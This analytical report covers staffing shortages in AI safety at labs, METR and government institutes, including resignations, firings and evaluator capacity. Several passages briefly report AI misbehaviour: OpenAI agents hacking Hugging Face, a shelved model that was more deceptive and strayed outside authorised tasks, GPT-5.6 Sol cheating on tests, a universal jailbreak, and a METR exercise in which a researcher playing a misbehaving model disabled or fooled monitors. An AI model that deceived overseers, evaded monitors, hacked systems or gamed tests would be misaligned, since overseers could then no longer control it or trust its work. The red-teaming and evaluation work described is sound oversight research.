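Outside the labs, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a stricter test from November, in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so an agent that saves a researcher time can still be unable to fill a vacancy.

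### Whether agents ease the shortage

The hopeful view is that agents relieve the shortage by doing work that juniors and contractors would otherwise do. A senior researcher who can hand an experiment to an agent doesn't have to train someone to run it, so each mentor can direct more research. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since safety's share of computing was about twice as large in AI-led research as in the company's research overall. Agents can also help with supervision. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one action in 47,000.

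The other reading is that agents help capabilities teams just as much, so there is more to make safe. Suppose a lab does 10 units of safety work but needs 20 to keep its models under control, leaving it 10 short. If agents triple both its capabilities work and its safety work, and the new models require three times as much safety work, the lab does 30 units, needs 60 and is 30 short. If agents only double its safety work while the need still triples, it is 40 short.

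The evidence for a speed-up is stronger in capabilities work than in safety research. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought much of the acceleration came from AI. There is no comparable estimate for safety research, but thezvi noted a discouraging sign in *AI #194* in November: GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

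As research speeds up, tasks that are hard to automate could also take up more of researchers' time and hold back progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). For example, a safety project might need 60 hours of coding and experiments and 40 hours of choosing the question and checking the results. If agents do the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 46 hours instead of 100, and human judgement accounts for 87% of the time, up from 40%. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would still take 40 hours. To double its output again, a lab would need more people with good judgement, or agents whose judgement it could trust.

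Anthropic's monitoring shows how much work AI agents could create for human reviewers. About 30,000 agents work on its internal platform at once. Each week, its systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity for further automated review and pass about 50 to people. If each transcript takes an hour to read, 50 a week is little more than one full-time job. Reading 1% of the flagged transcripts would take 25 full-time staff, and reading all of them would take 2,500, nearly half of Anthropic's workforce in September. Most are probably harmless, and nobody proposes to read them all, but if the automated reviewers turn out to miss serious problems, the company would suddenly need many more people who can recognise them.

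For now, then, agents do more to relieve the shortage of people who carry out experiments than of people who direct and check them. Similarly, Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers on their teams got far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

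Replacing junior researchers with agents could make the mentor shortage worse. Today's senior researchers developed their judgement partly by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. An organisation that stops hiring juniors saves its mentors' time immediately, but a few years later it will have fewer people ready to replace them. This would be safe only if agents could by then direct and check research as well as those mentors.

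## Resignations, dismissals and dissolved teams

Experienced researchers are the hardest people in AI safety to replace, so labs have to keep them as well as hire them. The labs do not publish how many safety staff leave each year, so outsiders have to rely on individual departures that the people involved or the press made public. Most of these were at OpenAI.

### Dissolved teams at OpenAI

Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, ten months after the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it then had. One of them, Jan Leike, said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then closed the team and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts" (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging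 safety talent*).

Leike went to Anthropic, and the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI put its co-founder John Schulman in charge of future safety work, but he also left for Anthropic that August, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, a Ukrainian news report. Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment and said that OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in it. Leike and Schulman, who left within months of each other, therefore gave opposite accounts of how much OpenAI had supported their work.

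Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two whom the company had fired. It also found that only three of the ten main contributors to a December 2023 post about Superalignment's research grants were still at the company the following May. That is a very high rate of loss, but the sample is tiny, and Transformer chose it after people had begun to leave. The ten also included OpenAI's heads of nonprofit initiatives and social impact, who were not researchers.

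Later in 2024, Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI, where he led work on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities). OpenAI dissolved his team as a result, and his colleague Rosie Campbell then left too, according to Futurism.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The closure may have weakened the mission's standing inside the company, but it is poor evidence of a cut in technical safety research, because the team was created to promote the mission.

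In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the change. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agreed separate senior people now handled biological and cyber risk, but disagreed about whether a team still existed. Nobody seemed to have lost a job, so headcount would have stayed the same.

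Merging safety with research could make safety work more effective, since safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can spot problems earlier. But it gives one executive responsibility for both speed and caution. If several managers each handle one type of risk, a danger that combines two types may get less attention. Staff numbers would not show these effects.

### Four resignations

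Zoë Hitzig, an economist and a junior fellow at Harvard, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because the company had begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig had spent two years there guiding safety policies and helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig feared that a business built on users' most private conversations would have reason to manipulate those users, but did not object to all advertising. OpenAI said that it labelled the advertisements clearly and that they did not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of ‘manipulation’ risk*.

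Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the company the same week with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma wrote about having seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no example from Anthropic. The company thanked Sharma and said that Sharma had not been head of safety or head of its broader safeguards, according to CNN (2026). Tech Brew (2026) reported that Sharma planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

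The most widely read resignation came from Jacob Coxon, who worked not on safety but on pretraining research, for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

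Coxon had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to comments to Axios reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. But Coxon feared that the company would have to cut corners as the race intensified. Neither lab immediately responded to the Associated Press, according to its story in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Coxon was a capabilities researcher, so the resignation made safety staff a very slightly larger share of Anthropic's workforce.

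In October, David Robinson made a more practical complaint in an essay for The Atlantic, arguing that OpenAI's culture relied on fixing problems as they arose and that this was too risky for such powerful systems. Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current policy on severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

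In extracts published by thezvi, Robinson also said that they could not recall a single OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment, called the underlying criticism "substantial and correct". If they are right, OpenAI lacks a kind of specialist that it has not been looking for and that other industries employ in large numbers. Hiring such specialists would not reduce the scarce supply of machine learning researchers.

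### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers on 1 October. Tomek Korbak worked on the safety team, while Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Unlike the four resignations, these dismissals are evidence about whom OpenAI was willing to lose.

The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood Research and was helping METR investigate how OpenAI's agents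 had hacked Hugging Face. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not publicly identified the information.

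The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that OpenAI gave no written reasons for firing them. Each reports being given a different reason. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, although Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. Balesni understood the complaint to be about talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was repeated access to an executive's email, which Wang called a mistake and had reported.

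All three had been pressing OpenAI on safety. Korbak and Balesni wanted labs to avoid designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning, and Wang had signed a letter calling for slower development. Korbak and Balesni believe this is why they lost their jobs.

Neither account is complete. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which leaves the reason for that dismissal unclear. The researchers are inferring the company's motive. The timing does little to show which account is right, because the leaked story concerned the kind of design they were campaigning against, so a genuine leak inquiry would have led to them whether or not they had done anything wrong. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, also denies leaking anything to The Information.

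In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge and said the document shared with three outside researchers was a harmless set of ideas, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed plans for sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said Beiermeister had discriminated against a colleague and that the dismissal was unrelated to any concerns Beiermeister had raised at work. Beiermeister called the discrimination charge "absolutely false".

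Three people are a small share of OpenAI's safety staff, which would have numbered about 153 in March if OpenAI matched Glass.ai's average for the labs. But Korbak and Balesni had jointly led an influential paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, and a newcomer would need years to build their contacts at other labs and evaluators. If Korbak is right that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, the dismissals could also make the remaining safety staff less effective.

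### Short of staff or short of influence

None of the four people who resigned in 2026 gave a lack of colleagues as their main reason. Robinson came closest, but was asking for a different kind of expert. Robinson said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that the trouble with alignment was not a lack of resources or effort but that "we don't know how". Leike's 2024 complaint about resources was about computing power.

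Influence better explains most of these cases. Leike disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, Hitzig disagreed with them about advertising, and Robinson thought they launched products too quickly. Sharma's letter is too vague to classify. Coxon argued that even a well-meaning company has little control over its pace when it is in a race.

Resignations give a lopsided view of safety staff's influence, because people who win an argument about safety have no reason to resign over it. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in the same week that news of the dismissals broke, and somebody inside the company presumably argued for that decision. Departures can show that some safety staff lost some arguments, but they can't show how often safety staff lose.

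People who see the same danger can also choose differently about resigning, partly because they differ on where they think they can do most good. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but he stayed. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also stayed, and wrote that more senior employees were more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

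The public also sees very few departures, and those it sees are unusual. Suppose a lab has 150 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and each group loses 10% of its people in a year, or 15 and 100 people respectively. If a third of the departing safety researchers publish their reasons but 2% of the departing capabilities researchers do, newspapers will report five departures from safety and two from capabilities. Safety will seem to have a serious retention problem even though both groups lose people at the same rate.

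Public criticism can also understate how many departing employees disagree with their company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, reported giving up shares in the company to be free to criticise it. Others with the same opinions may have kept their shares and said nothing. Kokotajlo suspected that several colleagues had left for similar reasons but could not speak for all of them (Fortune, 2024).

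Capabilities and product staff leave too. Two of xAI's co-founders quit within 24 hours in February 2026, leaving half of the original group. In April OpenAI lost the head of its science initiative and the leader of its Sora video team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher, left Google for OpenAI, and the chief executive of Sutskever's start-up went to Meta, as Axios reported. To show that labs are worse at keeping safety staff than other staff, someone would need to know how many people worked in each field and how many left. The labs have these figures but don't publish them.

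Even good exit figures would be a poor guide to the total supply unless they recorded where people went. Schulman, an alignment leader, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the field lost nobody. It may even have gained, because he had been running the team that refined OpenAI's models and wanted to spend more time on alignment. Sharma and Coxon, by contrast, left AI research altogether, at least for a while.

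Some people also change fields when they change employers. Lilian Weng, who was head of safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke, left in 2024 and was reportedly returning in 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement. Counts of departures and hires could show OpenAI losing a safety leader and later gaining a capabilities researcher, but its total headcount would show no change.

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in 2026 after less than a year and was reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. A company with only one person in a function can lose the whole function when that person leaves, even if its overall turnover is low.

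### Bargaining power over safety policy

Scarce staff who can easily find another job may be able to change a company's policy by threatening to leave. Their power depends on how many would go and how much it would cost to replace them. If a policy makes each of 20 safety researchers 30 percentage points more likely to resign, and each replacement costs $5 million, the expected loss is $30 million. Anthropic, with revenue of $35 billion a year, takes in that much in about eight hours. If the policy had the same effect on 1,000 employees of all kinds, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, or 16 days of revenue.

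On these invented figures, safety researchers have little financial leverage by themselves. They have much more if capabilities researchers join them, because a lab needs capabilities researchers to build its next model. Bad publicity adds to the cost, especially for a company about to sell shares.

OpenAI's staff have shown that they have power when they act together. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, about 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. Altman returned within five days, under pressure from both employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025). But four of the employees best known for worrying about safety, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed, and all four later left.

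A letter in July 2026 came closer to testing employees' bargaining power over safety. More than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed it, calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Wang guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. The companies were also dealing with models that had hacked real systems, which would have been a reason to pause even without the letter. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

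Coxon's resignation seems to have had a larger effect. Within weeks Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Anthropic later postponed its next large training run and moved capabilities staff to safety and security. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack only days before Coxon resigned, so it is impossible to say how much of this Coxon caused. Whatever influence the resignation had came from an audience of more than 100 million people, some of whom Anthropic wanted as customers, investors or recruits, rather than from the cost of replacing one researcher after four months.

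Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to hire and keep people. One example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately, which would have restricted what American states could do about dangerous AI. After fierce criticism, the company said it would rewrite that part. By Wiblin's account, however, it had not agreed to the most important change, which was to let states halt the training of a dangerous model. Much of the criticism came from outside Anthropic, and Wiblin is also urging employees to speak out.

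OpenAI responded similarly to the three researchers it fired. In a letter to its board and safety committees, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, and soon afterwards announced that it had tried out embedding researchers from METR and Redwood. But as thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules on what staff may tell outsiders, which the researchers also requested, would be stronger evidence of its commitment.

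The timing of share awards affects who can afford to use this power. Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, giving up a potentially very valuable stake. A colleague with several years of shares but no way to sell them has much more to lose by offending the company. Once the shares trade freely, that colleague can leave more easily, which makes a threat to resign more believable but also makes it easier to retire without saying anything.

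Axios found that some researchers worry this bargaining power may not last. If a lab could use AI systems to build more of its next model, a letter signed by a tenth of its staff would put less pressure on it.

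## Outside evaluators and government institutes short of staff

When safety staff lose an argument inside a lab, the next check on the company is outside evaluators and government institutes, which can test its models and publish the results. They recruit from the same pool of specialists as the labs but usually have less to offer.

### METR's money and METR's people

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that she would ideally make the organisation many times larger. She said it could raise the money but could not find enough people. METR had 35 staff at the time and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

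Barnes's statement is more credible because the head of a charity normally has reason to tell donors that money is short. It had only recently become true. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still appealing for donations and said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By mid-August, donors had committed around $71 million in six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* If each employee costs $600,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), $71 million would pay the existing team for more than three years, or a team of 118 for one year.

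METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* By August 2026 it had 35, which means its staff had grown by about 26% a year since March 2024. That is close to the growth rate of the whole safety field but far slower than that of the labs.

METR has still been able to hire. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, it told supporters that "strong interest from candidates" had helped it hire excellent researchers, some of them from top doctoral programmes, and that it had given full-time jobs to some of its best contractors. METR had reason to give donors good news, but this account and Barnes's can both be true. Teichman's interviewees described a field with many promising applicants and few who could work without close supervision.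 A small team can also train only a limited number of newcomers at once. If METR doubled in a year, it would have one newcomer to train for every experienced employee while the labs kept releasing models.

### What METR did in 2026, and what it could not do

The table draws on METR's list of updates, its progress report and press accounts.

| 2026 | METR's work | Company |
|---|---|---|
| March | Review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
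| March | Three-week attack on the systems that monitor internal AI agents | Anthropic |
| May | First Frontier Risk Report, on the agents that four companies use internally | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| May | Review of a risk report's section on automated R&D | Anthropic |
| June | Test of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | OpenAI |
| July to September | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with Redwood Research | OpenAI |
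| September | Test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Anthropic |
| October | Three-week attack on monitoring systems, with a Redwood employee | OpenAI |
| October and November | Reviews of two sections of a later risk report | Anthropic |
| August to November | Study of how fast the company is improving its models | Anthropic |

Six of the ten rows concern Anthropic alone, while Google and Meta appear only in the joint report. More staff would not necessarily make coverage more even, because METR needs a company's permission to see its unreleased models. The table lists only two tests of individual models before release, partly by choice. METR argued in June that regularly assessing a whole company is more promising than assessing one model at its public launch.

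Barnes said there was far more work than METR could cover. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked it for help. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. Neither named a project that METR had turned down, so it is hard to judge how much work the shortage prevents.

METR's best-known chart shows the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR could not determine the upper limit of the model's ability because it had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

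Harder tests take a lot of labour, though Lee did not blame a lack of staff. If METR had three people attempt each of 50 new 66-hour tasks, the attempts alone would take 9,900 hours, or about five years of one person's work. METR did add much longer tasks in November, relying on estimates of how long people would need.

AI could in principle do some of this work, but evaluators still need people to decide what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

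METR has to compete for security engineers as well as researchers, because its access to several labs' unreleased models makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for using public models in March and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff. DSIT, the government department responsible for it, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

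Britain pays these specialists far more than its usual civil service scales allow. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of a 2025 advert from the institute, lists a top package of £145,000, made up of £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, which adds almost £20,000 a year at this level.

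Even so, £145,000 is about $189,000 at $1.30 to the pound, a third less than the bottom of METR's range for evaluation staff. Part of the gap is due to salaries being generally higher in California than in London. But the labs also hire in London, and they can offer shares on top of salary.

The research scientist post at the AI Security Institute required a willingness to undergo deeper vetting and a security clearance for which applicants need at least two years of UK residence. The residence requirement rules out specialists who have just arrived from abroad. The institute's Misuse Red Team was still advertising for research engineers and scientists in September 2026, though one open advert does not show that a post is hard to fill.

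The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had just over 20 staff in late 2025. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September 2026, mentions funding of $10 million. If that is a yearly budget and a specialist costs $500,000, the money would pay for 20 specialists and leave nothing for computing. METR's donors committed seven times as much in six months.

CAISI also lost a specialist for reasons unrelated to money. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was reportedly about to become its director when the Commerce Department changed its mind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Researchers who see this happen may be less willing to leave a lab for a government job.

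The government's work is likely to grow. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that July's letter from lab employees asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Judging whether companies had slowed down would take experts who understand how the labs train models.

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, receives technical assistance from METR, so it draws on some of the same people as other organizations in the field.

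### Calling in experts during a crisis

In an emergency, a government needs specialists within days. LawAI examined the three most promising expedited routes for US federal hiring and found that even these routinely take three to six months.

| Hiring route | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The specialist's usual employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier labs |
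| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | Has no way to share the cost |

Security clearance takes longer still. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and clearance for the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. If hiring and clearance happened one after the other, a specialist could wait 9 to 18 months to start work. By comparison, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over several days. Clearance rules may also put off people who have used drugs, which LawAI thinks matters in Silicon Valley.

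Conflict-of-interest rules are another barrier. Many specialists hold shares or options in AI companies and might have to sell them to serve for a few weeks, then accept limits on their later work. Their employers may not want to lend them, because they need them more during a crisis. Agencies could also bid against one another for the few specialists who are available, since they do not share information about whom they are approaching.

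LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI thought this might be the only one of its six proposals that could meet the need alone.

The other proposals are easier to adopt. Agencies could list the AI experts they already employ and sign contracts before a crisis to keep outside specialists on retainer. Congress could create a new hiring authority or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies. Agencies could also speed up security clearances and recruit hiring managers who know enough about AI to judge applicants.

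A reserve would make existing specialists available faster, but it would not create new ones. It could also fail when the crisis begins at a lab. Suppose the reserve has 100 members and 30 of them work for the company whose model has escaped. The company will want those 30 to stay and fix the problem, and the government may not trust them to investigate their own employer. That would leave 70 members, and other labs might hold back some of those in case their own models have the same flaw. A good reserve would therefore need many members from universities, nonprofits and security firms.

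In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. They could begin without waiting for federal appointments, but OpenAI decided whom to invite.

### Whether models ship with less testing

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 is the best-documented case of incomplete outside testing. The UK institute judged the model the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. It also tested the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from misusing those skills, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards in general rather than for a single request.

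OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not properly test that version, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Transformer argued that the public therefore had only the company's word that the safeguards worked.

Nobody has said that the institute lacked staff for the second test. Its experts broke the first version in six hours, which suggests that team size was not the main obstacle. A larger team could have tested the fix faster with enough access to the final version, but OpenAI had no obligation to wait for the result.

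A lack of people more plausibly narrows what evaluators examine. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he has seen this in audits of large computer systems, where two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and nobody checks the rest. Krell's employer sells security services, but his description fits Parikh's account of questions that METR has no time to study. A model can go through several outside tests and still have an important weakness that none of them covered.

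### Whether releases wait for testers

金融界 warned that companies might instead have to delay products eventually if there were too few researchers to assess new models in time.

The most prominent delay of 2026 was caused by test results, not a shortage of testers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI had enough testers to find these problems. With fewer, it might have missed them and released the model on time.

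When outside testing is voluntary, a shortage of testers is more likely to lead to a rushed release than a delayed one, because a company that runs out of time for the tests can launch without them. OpenAI did this with part of the outside testing of GPT-5.5.

A bill under discussion in Washington would require large AI developers to have outsiders audit their security. Suppose each audit takes five people two months and all the qualified evaluators together have 20 testers. They could complete 24 audits a year. If companies wanted to release 36 models a year, 12 would still be waiting after the first year, enough to keep the testers busy for another six months. The government would then have to accept delays, exempt some models, allow shallower audits or find more testers.

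### Inspectors who used to work at the labs

Many of the people who check the labs used to work for them. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

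Evaluators who used to work at an AI lab may go easy on old colleagues, or may still own shares that a bad report could make less valuable. Those who hope to work at a lab later have a reason not to embarrass it, and that reason gets stronger as the gap between lab and evaluator pay widens. The gap between pay at METR and at the labs is mostly in shares.

One argument for hiring evaluators from AI labs is that people who have trained frontier models know which records a lab keeps, which shortcuts engineers take under pressure, and when a company's answer is incomplete. An evaluation organization without such staff might be formally more independent but easier to mislead. It can also help when evaluators join labs, because they may improve the labs' internal tests, though they could also teach the labs how to pass external ones.

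METR's record shows little sign of leniency. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of the most openly critical employees at OpenAI. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly in difficult tests, and gave OpenAI its findings before the model's release. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's development was speeding up. These examples cannot rule out subtler bias, such as in which questions METR chooses to investigate.

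Dependence on access may be a bigger threat than personal ties. METR accepts no money from frontier labs or their staff, but it takes free computing from them and cannot examine an unreleased model without the company's consent. Its report on Anthropic's pace ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to ETV Bharat. METR said this left the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Anthropic said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

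That makes METR's reputation especially important. ChinaTalk called its position a "monopoly on trust". If a team of a few dozen people that checks several competing labs loses its credibility or its best staff, no other evaluator could easily replace it.

### Pay, secondments, embedded evaluators and fees

Higher public pay would cost little by industry standards. Raising the pay of 100 British specialists from £145,000 to £220,000, roughly the bottom of METR's range, would cost £7.5 million a year in salaries. By comparison, DSIT has backed another AI body, its Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million. The harder problem is political, because a government would have to defend paying these specialists several times as much as other civil servants. Better pay could also simply move evaluators from METR to the British government.

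Secondments avoid part of the pay problem because the home employer can keep paying some or all of the salary. They also bring in people with recent experience, which matters when methods change within months. But a lab employee on loan to a regulator would have to judge either their own employer or one of its competitors. Secondments from universities carry less risk of such a conflict of interest and already fit the US rules, though academics rarely know the labs' internal systems as well as lab employees do. Jury duty for AI researchers, an idea also raised in ChinaTalk's discussion, could spread the work among people who would never apply for a job at an evaluator.

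Embedded evaluators work inside a lab but remain employees of another organisation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only certain information, such as customer data or details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

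Embedding can make a few people much more productive, because they no longer have to work out from the outside what employees already know. In METR's spring test at Anthropic, one METR researcher spent three weeks playing a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR found that a current model would have struggled to do this, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

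It is also a heavy commitment for a small evaluator, since six people are 17% of the staff METR had in August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have all signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, and a team of six at each would take 36 people, more than METR's whole staff that month. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades, and that six people at a frontier lab are only a pilot.

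In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but said the deals fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Using four evaluators reduces the dependence on METR and brings in specialists such as Goodfire's interpretability researchers.

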